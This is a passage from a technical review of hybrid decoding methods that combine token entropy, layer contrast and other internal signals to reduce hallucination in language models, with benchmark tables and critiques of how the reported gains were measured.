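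Entropy scaling can also apply the contrast most strongly where there is nothing to correct, because entropy is high wherever a text can continue in many good ways. This may be why it did worse than a fixed weight on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as writing at least 400 words. The share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction fell on all three smaller models tested, by less than a percentage point on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B but from 58.0% to 54.9% on Qwen2-7B.

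### Choosing which layer to contrast

DoLa compares the final layer with whichever candidate layer differs from it most. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, object that this rule relies on the final layer even when that layer's prediction is wrong. They instead choose a candidate layer by the entropy of its next-token distribution, taking the layer with the lowest entropy for TruthfulQA and the one with the highest for every other benchmark.

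The decoder also replaces the final distribution with an estimate of what it would be if the network had about five more layers. It takes the most probable tokens and keeps those whose probability has steadily risen or fallen through the last layers. It then fits a straight line to each token's probabilities and extends it. For example, a token that rises by 0.01 per layer to reach 0.20 at the final layer would get 0.25 five layers later. This step has its own gate, so the decoder extrapolates only if the divergence between the last two layers is very different from the divergence between the two layers before them.

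Tests on LLaMA-7B separate the two changes. The table gives the MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores on TruthfulQA.

| | DoLa's choice of layer | Lowest-entropy layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without extrapolation | 32.2 / 63.8 / 32.1 | 32.7 / 62.4 / 30.2 |
| With extrapolation | 34.3 / 62.8 / 33.6 | 36.1 / 63.7 / 37.0 |

Without extrapolation, the entropy rule scored half a point higher on MC1, about four of the 817 questions, and lower on the other two measures. With extrapolation, it beat DoLa's rule on all three. If this result holds up, the two changes work better together than their separate effects suggest. But the researchers tested the combinations on only one model. The scoring flaw that inflated DoLa's original results may also affect these, because contrasting with the word embedding, which contains no information about the question, still gave an MC2 of 61.2.

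The full method beat DoLa by 0.3 to 0.9 points on FACTOR and by 0.3 to 2.2 points on StrategyQA across the four LLaMA sizes. It also raised the share of written TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 1.2 to 2.4 points. But on the 33-billion-parameter model, its MC1 score was 29.9, below DoLa (30.5) and greedy decoding (31.7).

A more basic weakness is that someone has to decide whether low or high entropy marks the right layer. Das and colleagues made this choice by benchmark, treating all TruthfulQA questions as open-ended and all those from other benchmarks as factual. When they used the highest-entropy layer for TruthfulQA, MC1 fell from 36.1 to 30.2. A chatbot that receives both kinds of question would have to classify each one before using the rule.

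*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* changes only how DoLa chooses its contrast layer, basing the choice on attention. The researchers average each layer's attention weights over its heads to see how the layer distributes attention over the earlier tokens. They then choose the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the final layer's, is most widely spread, or is most concentrated.

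On LLaMA-7B, concentrated attention raised MC2 from 56.5 to 62.8 and MC3 from 30.5 to 36.5 compared with DoLa's own choice, but lowered MC1 from 34.6 to 33.4. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed a similar pattern, with a larger drop in MC1. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all the attention rules scored within 0.2 points of DoLa on every measure.

The choice of layer apparently makes almost no difference in those newer models. On Mistral-7B, the concentrated-attention rule gave identical scores on all three measures when the researchers used only half of the attention heads. If the early layers are all nearly uniform, as Yu and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no rule for choosing among them can change much. Contrast can also lower scores whichever rule chooses the layer. On FACTOR's news passages, Gemma-2-2B scored 67.7% without contrast, 46.5% with DoLa's rule and 44.0% to 52.7%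 with the attention rules.

The researchers call DoLa and the attention rules complementary, partly because they get different questions right. On LLaMA-33B, both DoLa and the spread-attention rule ranked a true answer first on 150 questions, only DoLa did on 111, and only the attention rule did on 87. A perfect way of choosing between them would get 348 questions right, compared with DoLa's total of 261, but the researchers didn't test a way of choosing. Any two imperfect choices of layer would probably disagree on some questions, so without a comparison between two arbitrary layers, the counts don't show that attention adds a new kind of evidence.

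### Learning when to contrast

DoLa contrasts layers at every step, even when the next word is easy. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can make a model "overthink". In one example, a mathematics answer only had to begin by restating the question, but DoLa made the model start calculating in the first sentence, and later steps built on the mistake.

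ActLCD trains a small network that uses the states and logits of several layers to switch layer contrast on or off at each token. The model decodes as in DoLa when the contrast is on and greedily when it is off.

To create training data, GPT-4o used reference answers to mark the wrong parts of the models' answers. Tokens in those parts got the label "contrast" and all others "don't contrast". The network first learned to imitate these labels. It then learned by reinforcement to maximise total reward over the whole answer, while avoiding actions rare in the labelled data.

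| | Contrast on | Contrast off |
|---|---|---|
| Label is "contrast" | +1 | −5 |
| Label is "don't contrast" | −1 | +2 |

The large penalty for missed errors makes the network switch on readily. The researchers report that recall rose from 61.0% under a default setting to 90.6% with these rewards, and precision rose from 69.4% to 71.4%.

However, the labels mark where the model was wrong, which is not always where contrast would have helped. If a model has never learned a person's birthplace, its answer will be labeled "contrast" even though comparing layers cannot supply the missing fact. Decoding each step both ways and checking which choice led to a better answer would give a more direct label.

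ActLCD still did better than DoLa on most tests. These are accuracies on StrategyQA, in per cent:

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | Confidence gate | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 75.3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 69.6 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 69.7 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 76.5 |

On GSM8K mathematics problems, DoLa lowered accuracy for four of the five models, while ActLCD raised it for all five, by 0.5 to 7.2 points. The researchers also measured how often models recommended software packages that don't exist. For JavaScript packages, DoLa raised this rate from 11.1% to 17.4% on Llama and from 12.9% to 22.4% on CodeGemma, while ActLCD lowered it to 8.6% and 11.3%. ActLCD had the lowest rate in 17 of 18 combinations of model and programming language.

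These results are good evidence that constant contrast can do harm and that a trained gate can avoid much of that harm. They are weaker evidence that layer contrast supplies missing facts, because the gate was trained on labelled answers, apparently to questions from the same benchmarks, while DoLa had no such training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, shown in the table as the "confidence gate" at the strictest of three thresholds. It did worse than greedy decoding on four of the five models, and they conclude that a model's confidence is not enough to decide when to apply contrast. But their gate applied contrast when the model was confident, the opposite of DeCoRe. DoLa's plausibility filter also blocks changes to the most confident predictions, so a gate like this often applies contrast where it can have no effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence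 about gates that apply contrast when entropy is high.

### An entropy gate for images

*See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies an entropy gate to models that describe images. Context-Aware Attention Intervention (CAI) increases attention to parts of the image when high entropy suggests the next word may be wrong. It targets mentions of objects that are not in the picture, which are failures of faithfulness to the image rather than of factual recall.

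At the bottom layer, CAI compares the current text token's state with every image patch and gives similar patches higher weights. It then uses the logit lens to compute the entropy at each later layer. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, CAI raises the next layer's attention scores for the image patches in proportion to their weights.

The researchers illustrate the gate with a street scene. In the later layers, the invented object "traffic light" had much higher entropy than "man", who was in the picture, and words such as "the" and "at" had low entropy. A gate that opens at high entropy therefore leaves most grammatical words alone, which should help keep the text fluent. The main experiments measure errors but not fluency.

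CAI can also use a second module, a contrast that subtracts the model's prediction without the image from its prediction with the image. This module acts at every step, even when the gate is closed. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, with accuracy measured on yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image. PAI is an earlier method that increases attention to the whole image at once and uses the same kind of contrast.

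| Method | Accuracy | Captions with an invented object | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 74.8% | 56.6% | 90 ms |
| PAI, attention only | 74.6% | 54.8% | 91 ms |
| PAI with contrast | 75.8% | 54.0% | 124 ms |
| CAI, attention only | 77.1% | 43.6% | 92 ms |
| CAI with contrast | 83.7% | 39.6% | 131 ms |

The benefit of a gated correction can depend heavily on the task, even for the same model. For captions, the gated attention step provides 13 of the 17 points of improvement. For the yes-or-no questions, the ungated contrast adds 6.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the attention step alone.

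Besides using a gate, CAI chooses which parts of the image to emphasise, so its advantage over PAI does not show how much the gate contributes. Testing CAI with the same patch weights but no gate would separate the two effects. The closest test compared three entropy thresholds, and the middle one worked best. Lei and colleagues also tuned CAI's settings, partly on some of the questions behind the accuracy column, but ran PAI with its default settings.

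They offer a theorem to explain why the gate should open at high entropy. It states that a small increase in attention improves the prediction if entropy is high and the change points towards the right word. But a small enough change in that direction would improve the prediction at any entropy, so the theorem does not show why the gate should open at high-entropy steps rather than others.

The paper also shows a caption in which the gate missed an error. The model mentioned a plane that was not in the picture, but the entropy stayed below the threshold in several layers, so CAI did not intervene. Lei and colleagues describe this as an inherent limitation of gates based on uncertainty. They suggest the ungated contrast as a safeguard, but they don't show that it removed the plane from the caption.

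### What an entropy gate gives up, and what it protects

If an on–off gate stays closed at a step, even a good correction cannot repair an error there. In the earlier invented set of 40 wrong answers, token entropy flags 20 and a probe flags the other 20. If a decoder uses the probe to correct words only when entropy is high, it will never act on the 20 errors that only the probe detects, even though the two signals are perfectly complementary as detectors.

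A gate may miss some errors that could be repaired, since many of the confident errors in *HACK* were on questions that the models could answer under another prompt. Missing these errors matters less when the correction is a layer contrast, because the plausibility filter would often block the change anyway. CAI changes attention inside the network, where no such filter applies, so its gate may exclude errors that the correction could have repaired.

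The main argument for gating is that most tokens are already right. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 4 are wrong, and a correction repairs half of the wrong tokens it acts on but spoils 1% of the right ones. If it acts at every step, it repairs 2 tokens and spoils about 2, leaving about 4 errors. If a gate limits it to 20 steps that include 3 of the 4 errors, it repairs 1.5 tokens on average and spoils about 0.2. The gate misses one error, but the answer ends up with about 2.7 errors on average.

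Gating could also save time, but only if the decoder can read the gate signal before it computes the correction. CAI can do this for its attention step, which made decoding only 3% slower. DeCoRe has to run the masked model at every step, because its weight is almost never exactly zero. ActLCD was 3–5% slower than DoLa and 7–62% slower than greedy decoding, so its switch improved accuracy without saving computation.

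A gate can use more than entropy. ActLCD's network uses internal states as well as logits, so it could learn to open at some confident errors, though Zhang and colleagues do not report how often it does. A simpler gate would open whenever either entropy or a probe flags a step. In the invented set, the correction would then act on all 40 errors. In a real model, the gate would also open more often on words that are already right, so it would help overall only if the correction rarely makes them wrong.

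## How do decoders merge signals into one score for each candidate?

A gate based on token entropy sets how strongly a correction acts, but it has the same value for every candidate word. Other hybrid decoders compute a separate internal signal for each candidate and merge it with that candidate's probability. If $u(v)$ is a signal that tends to be higher for wrong words, the fused score is

$$s(v) = \log p_L(v) - \lambda\,u(v)$$

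where $\lambda$ sets how much the signal counts. Subtracting $\lambda u(v)$ from the log-probability is the same as multiplying the probability by $e^{-\lambda u(v)}$, so decoders that add and decoders that multiply can be doing the same thing. The logarithms in this section are natural ones, which give entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

### Overturning a confident choice

A less probable candidate $b$ overtakes the top candidate $a$ when

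$$\lambda\,[u(a) - u(b)] > \ln\frac{p_L(a)}{p_L(b)}$$

A fused score that subtracts a penalty from each candidate's log-probability can change the model's choice even when token entropy is low. Suppose a model wrongly gives Sydney a probability of 0.88 as the capital of Australia, Canberra 0.10 and Melbourne 0.02. The token entropy is 0.61 bits, so a gate that opens at 1 bit stays closed. DeCoRe (Gema et al.) scales its contrast by token entropy, so it would apply only a weak correction. The fused score picks Canberra once Sydney's penalty is 2.2 nats larger than Canberra's, which offsets the gap between their log-probabilities.

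A fused score, like any ungated correction, can also make the model replace a correct answer it was confident in, so the score needs a signal that stays reliable when the model is confident.

The plausibility filter limits both the benefit and the harm. At the usual strength of 0.1, Canberra passes because its probability is above 0.088, while Melbourne does not. As in DoLa, a word with a probability above 0.91 is always safe at this strength, because no other word can pass the filter. At a strength of 0.001, a word would need a probability above 0.999 to be safe.

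### A candidate's activation over the prompt

Activation Decoding, an early method of this kind, looks for traces of the answer in the prompt. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "hyposmia", a reduced sense of smell. With greedy decoding, the model wrongly answered "hearing". But when the researchers applied the logit lens to the model's state at "hyposmia", "smell" already stood out.

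They first tested the idea with Llama-2-7B-chat on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts. They counted an answer as activated if it was among the top 50 words at layer 26 of 32, read at the last token of the prompt's subject. Among the answers they graded by hand, 81% of the right ones and 24% of the wrong ones were activated.

To avoid having to mark the subject, they then used every token in the prompt. Let $a_i(v)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives candidate $v$ at prompt position $i$. A softmax over the positions turns these activations into shares $\tilde a_i(v)$, and the contextual entropy is

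$$E(v) = -\sum_i \tilde a_i(v)\,\ln \tilde a_i(v)$$

A word that is active at one position has a lower entropy than a word that is equally active everywhere. On a set of 700 right and 325 wrong answers, this entropy had an AUROC of just over 0.75. Merging it with the answer's likelihood gave a better detector than likelihood alone, by at least 0.02 AUROC on both that set and the hand-graded one. It also beat likelihoods adjusted with DoLa's layer contrast. This is direct evidence that the signal adds something to probability, though the hand-graded set contains only 87 wrong answers and Chen and colleagues report no interval for the gain. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied late-settling tokens or image captions.)

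The decoder uses $E(v)$ as the penalty $u(v)$, sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and applies a plausibility filter. Because the entropy depends only on the prompt, the decoder can compute it for the whole vocabulary before generating the answer. This limits the extra time to 23%, but each word's penalty then stays the same at every step of the answer.

Under the printed formula, the penalty can have very little effect on which candidate the decoder chooses. An activation is a probability between 0 and 1, so the softmax can give one position at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. The entropies of two candidates can therefore differ by at most about 0.12 nats, and even with $\lambda = 1$ the decoder could reverse only a lead of 13% or less. That seems too small to explain the effects Chen and colleagues report. Their pseudocode omits the softmax over positions, so it is unclear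 which version produced the results.

### What Activation Decoding changed

These are the published results, in per cent, for three sizes of Llama-2-chat on TruthfulQA's written answers. The last row is calculated from the others, assuming the judge counted every refusal as true.

| Greedy → Activation Decoding | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 62.9 → 63.2 | 66.5 → 64.3 | 68.8 → 65.7 |
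| True and informative | 55.8 → 59.1 | 57.5 → 62.3 | 47.1 → 55.7 |
| Refusals | 12.7 → 9.7 | 13.6 → 5.5 | 30.0 → 15.7 |
| True, leaving out refusals | 57.5 → 59.2 | 61.2 → 62.2 | 55.4 → 59.3 |

Most of the improvement on the larger models came from answering questions they would otherwise have refused. The answers themselves became only 1 to 4 points more accurate.

Gains were similar on question sets scored only on correct answers. Exact matches rose by 0.9 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA and by 1.2 to 2.8 on Natural Questions. When the researchers chose the settings on TruthfulQA instead of on the question set itself, the 7B model gained only 0.6 and 0.3 points, less than with DoLa, but the larger models kept nearly all their gains.

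Chen and colleagues also applied Activation Decoding and DoLa together and call the two patterns complementary "to some extent". Across three question sets and three model sizes, the combination scored higher on exact match than Activation Decoding alone in two of nine cases, by at most 0.2 points. It tied in two and scored lower in five, by up to 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues warn that methods of this type often create new errors while correcting old ones.

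On the base Llama-2-7B model, ranking TruthfulQA's reference answers by contextual entropy alone raised MC2 from 43.4 to 61.1 but lowered MC1 from 28.5 to 27.1. This result needs caution because every token has nearly the same entropy under the formula as printed. If an answer's score is the sum over its tokens, the ranking mostly reflects answer length, much as in the scoring flaw that inflated DoLa's results.

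### Entropy across layers

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, compute entropy over layers instead of prompt positions. Like DoLa, their decoder, END, starts from the observation that words carrying facts often gain probability in later layers. DoLa compares every candidate with the same early layer, but Wu and colleagues found that candidates gain probability at different depths and speeds, so END tracks each candidate's probability across a range of layers.

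It reads the candidate's probability $p_\ell(v)$ at each layer in a set $S$, converts these into shares that sum to one, and takes their entropy:

$$q_\ell(v) = \frac{p_\ell(v)}{\sum_{i\in S} p_i(v)}, \qquad C(v) = -\sum_{\ell\in S} q_\ell(v)\,\ln q_\ell(v)$$

The new score is $p_L(v)\,e^{-\lambda C(v)}$. The paper's text makes clear that the researchers intend the decoder to reward sharply rising words and penalise steady ones, but the entropy formula is printed without its minus sign, which would reverse the effect.

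Here is the earlier example, with invented probabilities at four layers:

| | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, from the earliest layer to the last | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.002, 0.003, 0.005, 0.10 |
| Share of the total at each layer | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.91 |
| Cross-layer entropy, nats | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.220 | 0.067 |
| Score with λ = 3 | 0.014 | 0.030 |

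Sydney still has the higher score with $\lambda = 1$, but Canberra overtakes it with $\lambda = 3$, even though the model gave Sydney a probability of 88%. If the two words' scores were swapped, $\lambda = 3$ would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Neither this quantity nor contextual entropy is token entropy, despite the shared name:

| | What the probabilities are spread over | Values at each step |
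|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Candidate words | One |
| Contextual entropy | Positions in the prompt | One per candidate |
| Cross-layer entropy | Layers of the network | One per candidate |

A decoder such as END combines a candidate's final probability with a measure of how unevenly that probability was distributed over the layers, rather than combining token entropy with layer contrast.

Cross-layer entropy also ignores the order of the layers. A word whose probability is 0.90 in the first of four layers and 0.10 in the other three has a cross-layer entropy of 0.84 nats, compared with 1.39 for a word whose probability stays constant. END would give the first word a smaller penalty even though its probability fell. Wu and colleagues describe the measure as capturing growth, which is true only if the candidates that pass the filter have mostly risen in probability across the layers.

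Over $n$ layers, cross-layer entropy can't exceed $\ln n$, so END can change the ratio between two candidates' probabilities by a factor of at most $n^\lambda$. With eight layers, that limit is 512 for $\lambda = 3$ and 2.8 for $\lambda = 0.5$. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 1 and 3 for TruthfulQA's written answers and between 0.25 and 0.5 for multiple-choice questions and ordinary question answering. So on most benchmarks, END could change the top candidate only when the probabilities were already fairly close.

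Its filter, with a strength of 0.001 to 0.1, mainly saves computation. According to the paper, candidates that fail the filter keep their original logits. Unless the software also bars them from being chosen, they could outrank candidates that passed when $\lambda$ is high. In the example with $\lambda = 3$, Melbourne would keep its 0.02 and overtake Sydney, which falls to 0.014.

### END's results and the fall in refusals

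The table compares four decoders on Llama-2-7B-chat, in per cent:

| | Greedy | DoLa | Activation Decoding | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written: true | 58.4 | 61.9 | 55.1 | 66.7 |
| TruthfulQA, written: informative | 80.5 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 94.1 |
| TruthfulQA, written: true and informative | 39.4 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA, written: refusals | 20.3 | 14.0 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
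| FACTOR, expert questions | 64.8 | 47.9 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.7 | 61.7 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0 | 56.6 | 60.6 | 57.2 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 21.8 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 |

END's largest gain is in written answers that are both true and informative. Fewer refusals explain only part of this gain, because the answers the model did give were also true more often. Assuming every refusal was counted as true, the share of true answers among the questions it answered rose from 48% to 65%.

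The pattern held for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On Qwen, the overall share of true answers fell from 73.6% to 70.8%, but refusals fell from 34.2% to 8.6%, so accuracy on the answered questions rose by about 8 points. An older Mistral model, v0.1, stopped writing sensible text under END. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model whose original predictions are reliable.

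END's 22-point gain depends heavily on the judge and set-up. For the same model and greedy decoding, Chen and colleagues report that 55.8% of answers were true and informative, against 39.4% in the table. They also report 59.1% for Activation Decoding, only 2 points below END's score in the table. Wu and colleagues re-ran the comparison because the original GPT-3 judge was no longer available, so it is fairer to compare END with their own baselines.

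END also tends to produce more detailed answers, and some of the detail is doubtful. When asked what happens to a carp that swims up the Yellow River's waterfall, the model answered "I have no comment" with greedy decoding. With END, it answered that the fish would probably die from a drop in water pressure at the top. The paper presents this second answer as truthful and informative. The answer avoids the legend that the carp turns into a dragon, but its explanation looks invented.

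Scores that do not depend on a judge improved much less. The 1.7-point gain on the expert part of FACTOR amounts to 4 of 236 questions. The gains of 2.5 points on TriviaQA and 2.2 on Natural Questions are better evidence that END recovers some facts, since a refusal or a well-phrased evasion scores nothing on those benchmarks. However, these gains are only 0.5 and 1.0 points larger than those of Activation Decoding.

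The gains may be this modest partly because the two parts of the score usually agree. In most of the cases Wu and colleagues inspected, the most probable candidates also had low cross-layer entropies. This agreement protects ordinary text from damage, but it also means that cross-layer entropy seldom changes the choice. END's extra computation slowed the 7B model by only 8%, from 39.4 to 36.1 tokens per second.

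### Disagreement within a whole span

A single token is often too little to judge an answer by, since "The" could begin a true sentence or a false one. The CoCoA decoder, introduced in *Listen to the Layers* (2026), therefore scores short spans of text. When the final layer gives several plausible tokens, CoCoA has the model continue from each one and compares the resulting spans.

For each span, it averages the hidden states of the tokens at every middle layer, which gives one vector $h_\ell$ per layer. It then measures how much the direction of this vector changes from one layer to the next:

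$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=m}^{n-1}\bigl(1 - \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})\bigr)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the first and last middle layers, and $N$ is the number of middle layers. A second version compares each middle layer with the final one. The researchers assume that a model settles on a stable representation when it recalls a fact, and that an unstable representation suggests a hallucination.

END and CoCoA make nearly opposite assumptions about change across layers. END rewards a word whose probability changes sharply, while CoCoA penalises a span whose representation changes. Both could be right, because CoCoA measures hidden states in the middle third of the network and END measures output probabilities, often in later layers. But knowing only that the layers disagree isn't enough to tell whether an answer is more or less likely to be true.

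CoCoA has two ways of merging $D$ with the span's probability $p$:

$$s_{\text{plain}} = \ln p - \alpha D, \qquad s_{\text{gated}} = (1 + \alpha D)\,\ln p$$

In this paper, $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, not the strength of a filter. The plain version subtracts the same penalty however likely a span is. The gated version multiplies the penalty by the span's surprisal, $-\ln p$, so it barely penalizes very likely spans.

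The two can choose differently. In this invented case, $\alpha$ is 2.5, the value that the researchers used in many of their experiments:

| | Probability | Disagreement | Plain score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span A | 0.60 | 0.5 | −1.76 | −1.15 |
| Span B | 0.30 | 0.1 | −1.45 | −1.50 |

The plain version picks B, because A's large disagreement outweighs its lead. The gated version picks A, because a span with a probability of 0.60 is not surprising enough to receive a large penalty. Like an entropy gate, CoCoA's gate therefore protects high-probability text even when it is wrong.

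Even the plain version can't overturn a token with a very high probability, because CoCoA compares spans only where at least one other token has 30% or more of the top token's probability. If the top token's probability is above 0.77, no other token can reach that level, so the decoder picks the top token. In the example where the model gives Sydney 0.88, neither version would compute a disagreement score.

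### How much of CoCoA's gain comes from disagreement

The main tests used the gated version. The table shows its TruthfulQA results, in per cent, when it compares consecutive layers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the written answers.

| Greedy → gated CoCoA | True × informative | Refusals | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 → 50.2 | 13.5 → 22.1 | 39.4 → 45.0 | 58.8 → 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9 → 53.4 | 20.3 → 15.5 | 45.7 → 52.0 | 65.6 → 58.3 |
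| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 → 42.3 | 6.0 → 6.5 | 38.3 → 42.4 | 57.2 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.7 → 40.2 | 22.5 → 37.3 | 39.8 → 43.3 | 60.0 → 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.2 → 51.9 | 18.8 → 18.5 | 42.7 → 46.1 | 61.8 → 51.8 |

CoCoA raised MC1 on all five models, so it ranked a true answer first more often. But it lowered MC2 on all five, which means the false answers together gained probability. It improved written answers on Llama and Mistral but not on Qwen. It also made Llama and the 14B Qwen model refuse more often, which END and Activation Decoding did not.

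Part of the Llama gain comes from span search alone. With $\alpha = 0$, the decoder ignores disagreement between layers and picks the most probable span. This raised the combined score from 37.8% to 42.2%, about a third of the full gain. It also accounts for the extra refusals, since the refusal rate was already 23.3% without the disagreement penalty. On the questions the model did not refuse, the score rose from 40.0% to 51.9% with span search alone and to 60.8% with the penalty added, so span search produced more than half of that gain.

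The remaining gain is considerable, and on Llama it barely changed for weights between 1 and 6. At weights of 10 or more, most of it disappeared.

The benefit of gating is less clear. On Llama with $\alpha = 1$, gating raised the combined score from 47.8% to 50.2% when the decoder compared consecutive layers, but lowered it from 49.2% to 48.1% when the decoder compared each middle layer with the last. With refusals left out, gating helped in both cases.

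Results on other tasks were mixed too. On Natural Questions with a supporting passage, exact matches rose from 48.3% to 51.2% for the 14B Qwen model, changed by half a point for Llama and fell slightly for Mistral. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts what the model has learned, the Qwen model dropped from 45.2% to 40.9%, and the other two also dropped slightly. A span that follows an altered passage may produce more internal disagreement because it conflicts with the model's memory. The penalty would then push the model back towards memory. The researchers did not test this explanation.

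When CoCoA compared each middle layer with the last, the share of Llama's news summaries that the judge found free of fabricated content rose from 73.1% to 76.9%. CoCoA took about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy decoding, while DeCoRe took 2.2 times as long in the same test.

### Averaging two contrasts

LayerCake merges two contrasts of the same kind, each comparing the intact model with an altered version. One altered version suppresses attention to punctuation and start-of-text markers in the first five layers, and the other suppresses attention to content words, such as nouns and verbs, in layers 5 to 16. (LayerCake and END are both by Wu and colleagues, but the two groups are different.)

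If $p_P$ and $p_C$ are the predictions of the two weakened versions, averaging the two contrasts gives

$$s(v) = (1+\alpha)\log p_L(v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log p_P(v) + \log p_C(v)\bigr]$$

A word therefore scores well if it is likely in the intact model and loses probability when the model can't use punctuation, content words or both. The TruthfulQA scores for LLaMA2-7B show what each contrast contributes:

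| | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 34.2 | 60.4 | 32.6 |
| Punctuation contrast | 36.2 | 66.9 | 36.9 |
| Content-word contrast | 37.7 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| Average of both | 37.7 | 66.7 | 38.1 |

The average roughly matches the better contrast on MC1 and MC2 and beats both on MC3 by 0.9 points. This is useful because neither contrast is best on every measure, but the margin is small. The combined method's MC3 ranged from 35.8 to 38.2 when Wu and colleagues varied the threshold for suppressing punctuation.

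On Natural Questions, the content-word contrast alone raised exact matches from 18.2% to 19.9%, and averaging it with the punctuation contrast raised them to 21.6%. The paper doesn't report a score for the punctuation contrast alone on this dataset, so the extra 1.7 points could come from combining the two or from the punctuation contrast being better on its own.

### Multiplying weights for each signal

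*NDAD* (Qiu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate merger of these methods. Its decoder masks important attention heads at several layers, as DeCoRe does with retrieval heads, to see what the model would predict without access to factual information. It then gives each layer's signal two weights. The global weight is higher when the layer's masked logits point in a similar direction to its original ones. The local weight is set separately for each candidate and estimates whether unlikely words in the masked prediction are developing into that candidate.

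NDAD multiplies the two weights and squares the product, so that a signal counts only if both are high. It adds up the weighted signals across layers to form a "hallucination distribution" $P_H$, then adjusts the final logits $z$ by one step:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \alpha\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}(P_H, p_L)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction in which the divergence grows fastest. Subtracting the gradient makes the divergence smaller, so the formula moves the output towards $P_H$. In their conference slides, however, Qiu and colleagues describe this step as steering the model away from hallucinations. Either the sign is wrong or $P_H$ does not represent what its name suggests.

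The ablations leave little for the two weights to explain. Reading notes on *NDAD* list these averages of MC1, MC2 and MC3 on TruthfulQA for the base version of Llama-2-7B, along with accuracy on GSM8K:

| | TruthfulQA average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.14 | 13.95 |
| SLED | 42.87 | 14.63 |
| NDAD with random heads | 42.87 | 13.95 |
| NDAD without the local weight | 42.15 | 14.10 |
| NDAD without the global weight | 42.92 | 14.63 |
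| NDAD | 43.00 | 14.86 |

NDAD scores 0.13 points higher on TruthfulQA than SLED, an earlier decoder that also adjusts the final logits using predictions from other layers. NDAD's local weight adds 0.85 points, while its global weight adds only 0.08. Without the global weight, NDAD answers one fewer of the 817 MC1 questions correctly.

Masking random heads worked almost as well on TruthfulQA as masking the important ones. chipkkang9 (2026), who reviewed the paper on a personal blog, argues that this result weakens the explanation based on important heads but doesn't show that the decoder fails. The review asks for repeated random trials. On GSM8K, random heads did no better than greedy decoding, so the choice of heads may matter more for reasoning. But the difference there is only 0.9 points, or about 12 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems.

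## Do the gains of hybrid decoders show that the signals are complementary?

The published gains of hybrid decoders are weak evidence that their signals complement each other. A hybrid can beat plain decoding because its designers tuned more settings, or because it filters out unlikely words or refuses fewer questions. Few researchers have run the comparison needed to rule out these explanations.

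### The four-cell comparison

To test two signals, A and B, a researcher needs four decoders: one that uses neither signal, one that uses only A, one that uses only B and one that uses both. If their accuracies are $s_0$, $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_{AB}$, two quantities matter:

$$\text{gain over the better signal} = s_{AB} - \max(s_A, s_B)$$

$$\text{interaction} = (s_{AB} - s_A) - (s_B - s_0)$$

The hybrid's gain over the better single signal shows whether it is worth building. The interaction is the gain from adding B to A minus the gain from adding B to plain decoding. It is negative if the two corrections repair some of the same errors, and positive if their combined gain is larger than the sum of their separate gains. Signals can be complementary without a positive interaction. If A repairs 20 errors and B repairs 15 different ones, the interaction is zero and both are useful.

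Token entropy can't choose a word by itself, so a gate needs a different version of the third decoder. The researcher can build a sham gate that applies the same correction equally often, but at random steps. If the correction's weight varies with entropy, the sham gate shuffles the weights among the steps. If the sham gate works as well as the real one, that would mean only the average strength of the correction matters.

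All four decoders also need the same amount of tuning. Suppose layer contrast raises a model's true accuracy from 50% to 52% at every setting, and a second signal has no effect. The researcher scores each setting on a small set of questions, where chance variation has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and reports the best result. Layer contrast has five strength settings and the second signal has five thresholds, so the hybrid has 25 combinations.

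| Decoder | True accuracy | Settings tried | Best score, on average | Best score if each had 25 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 1 | 50.0% | 52.0% |
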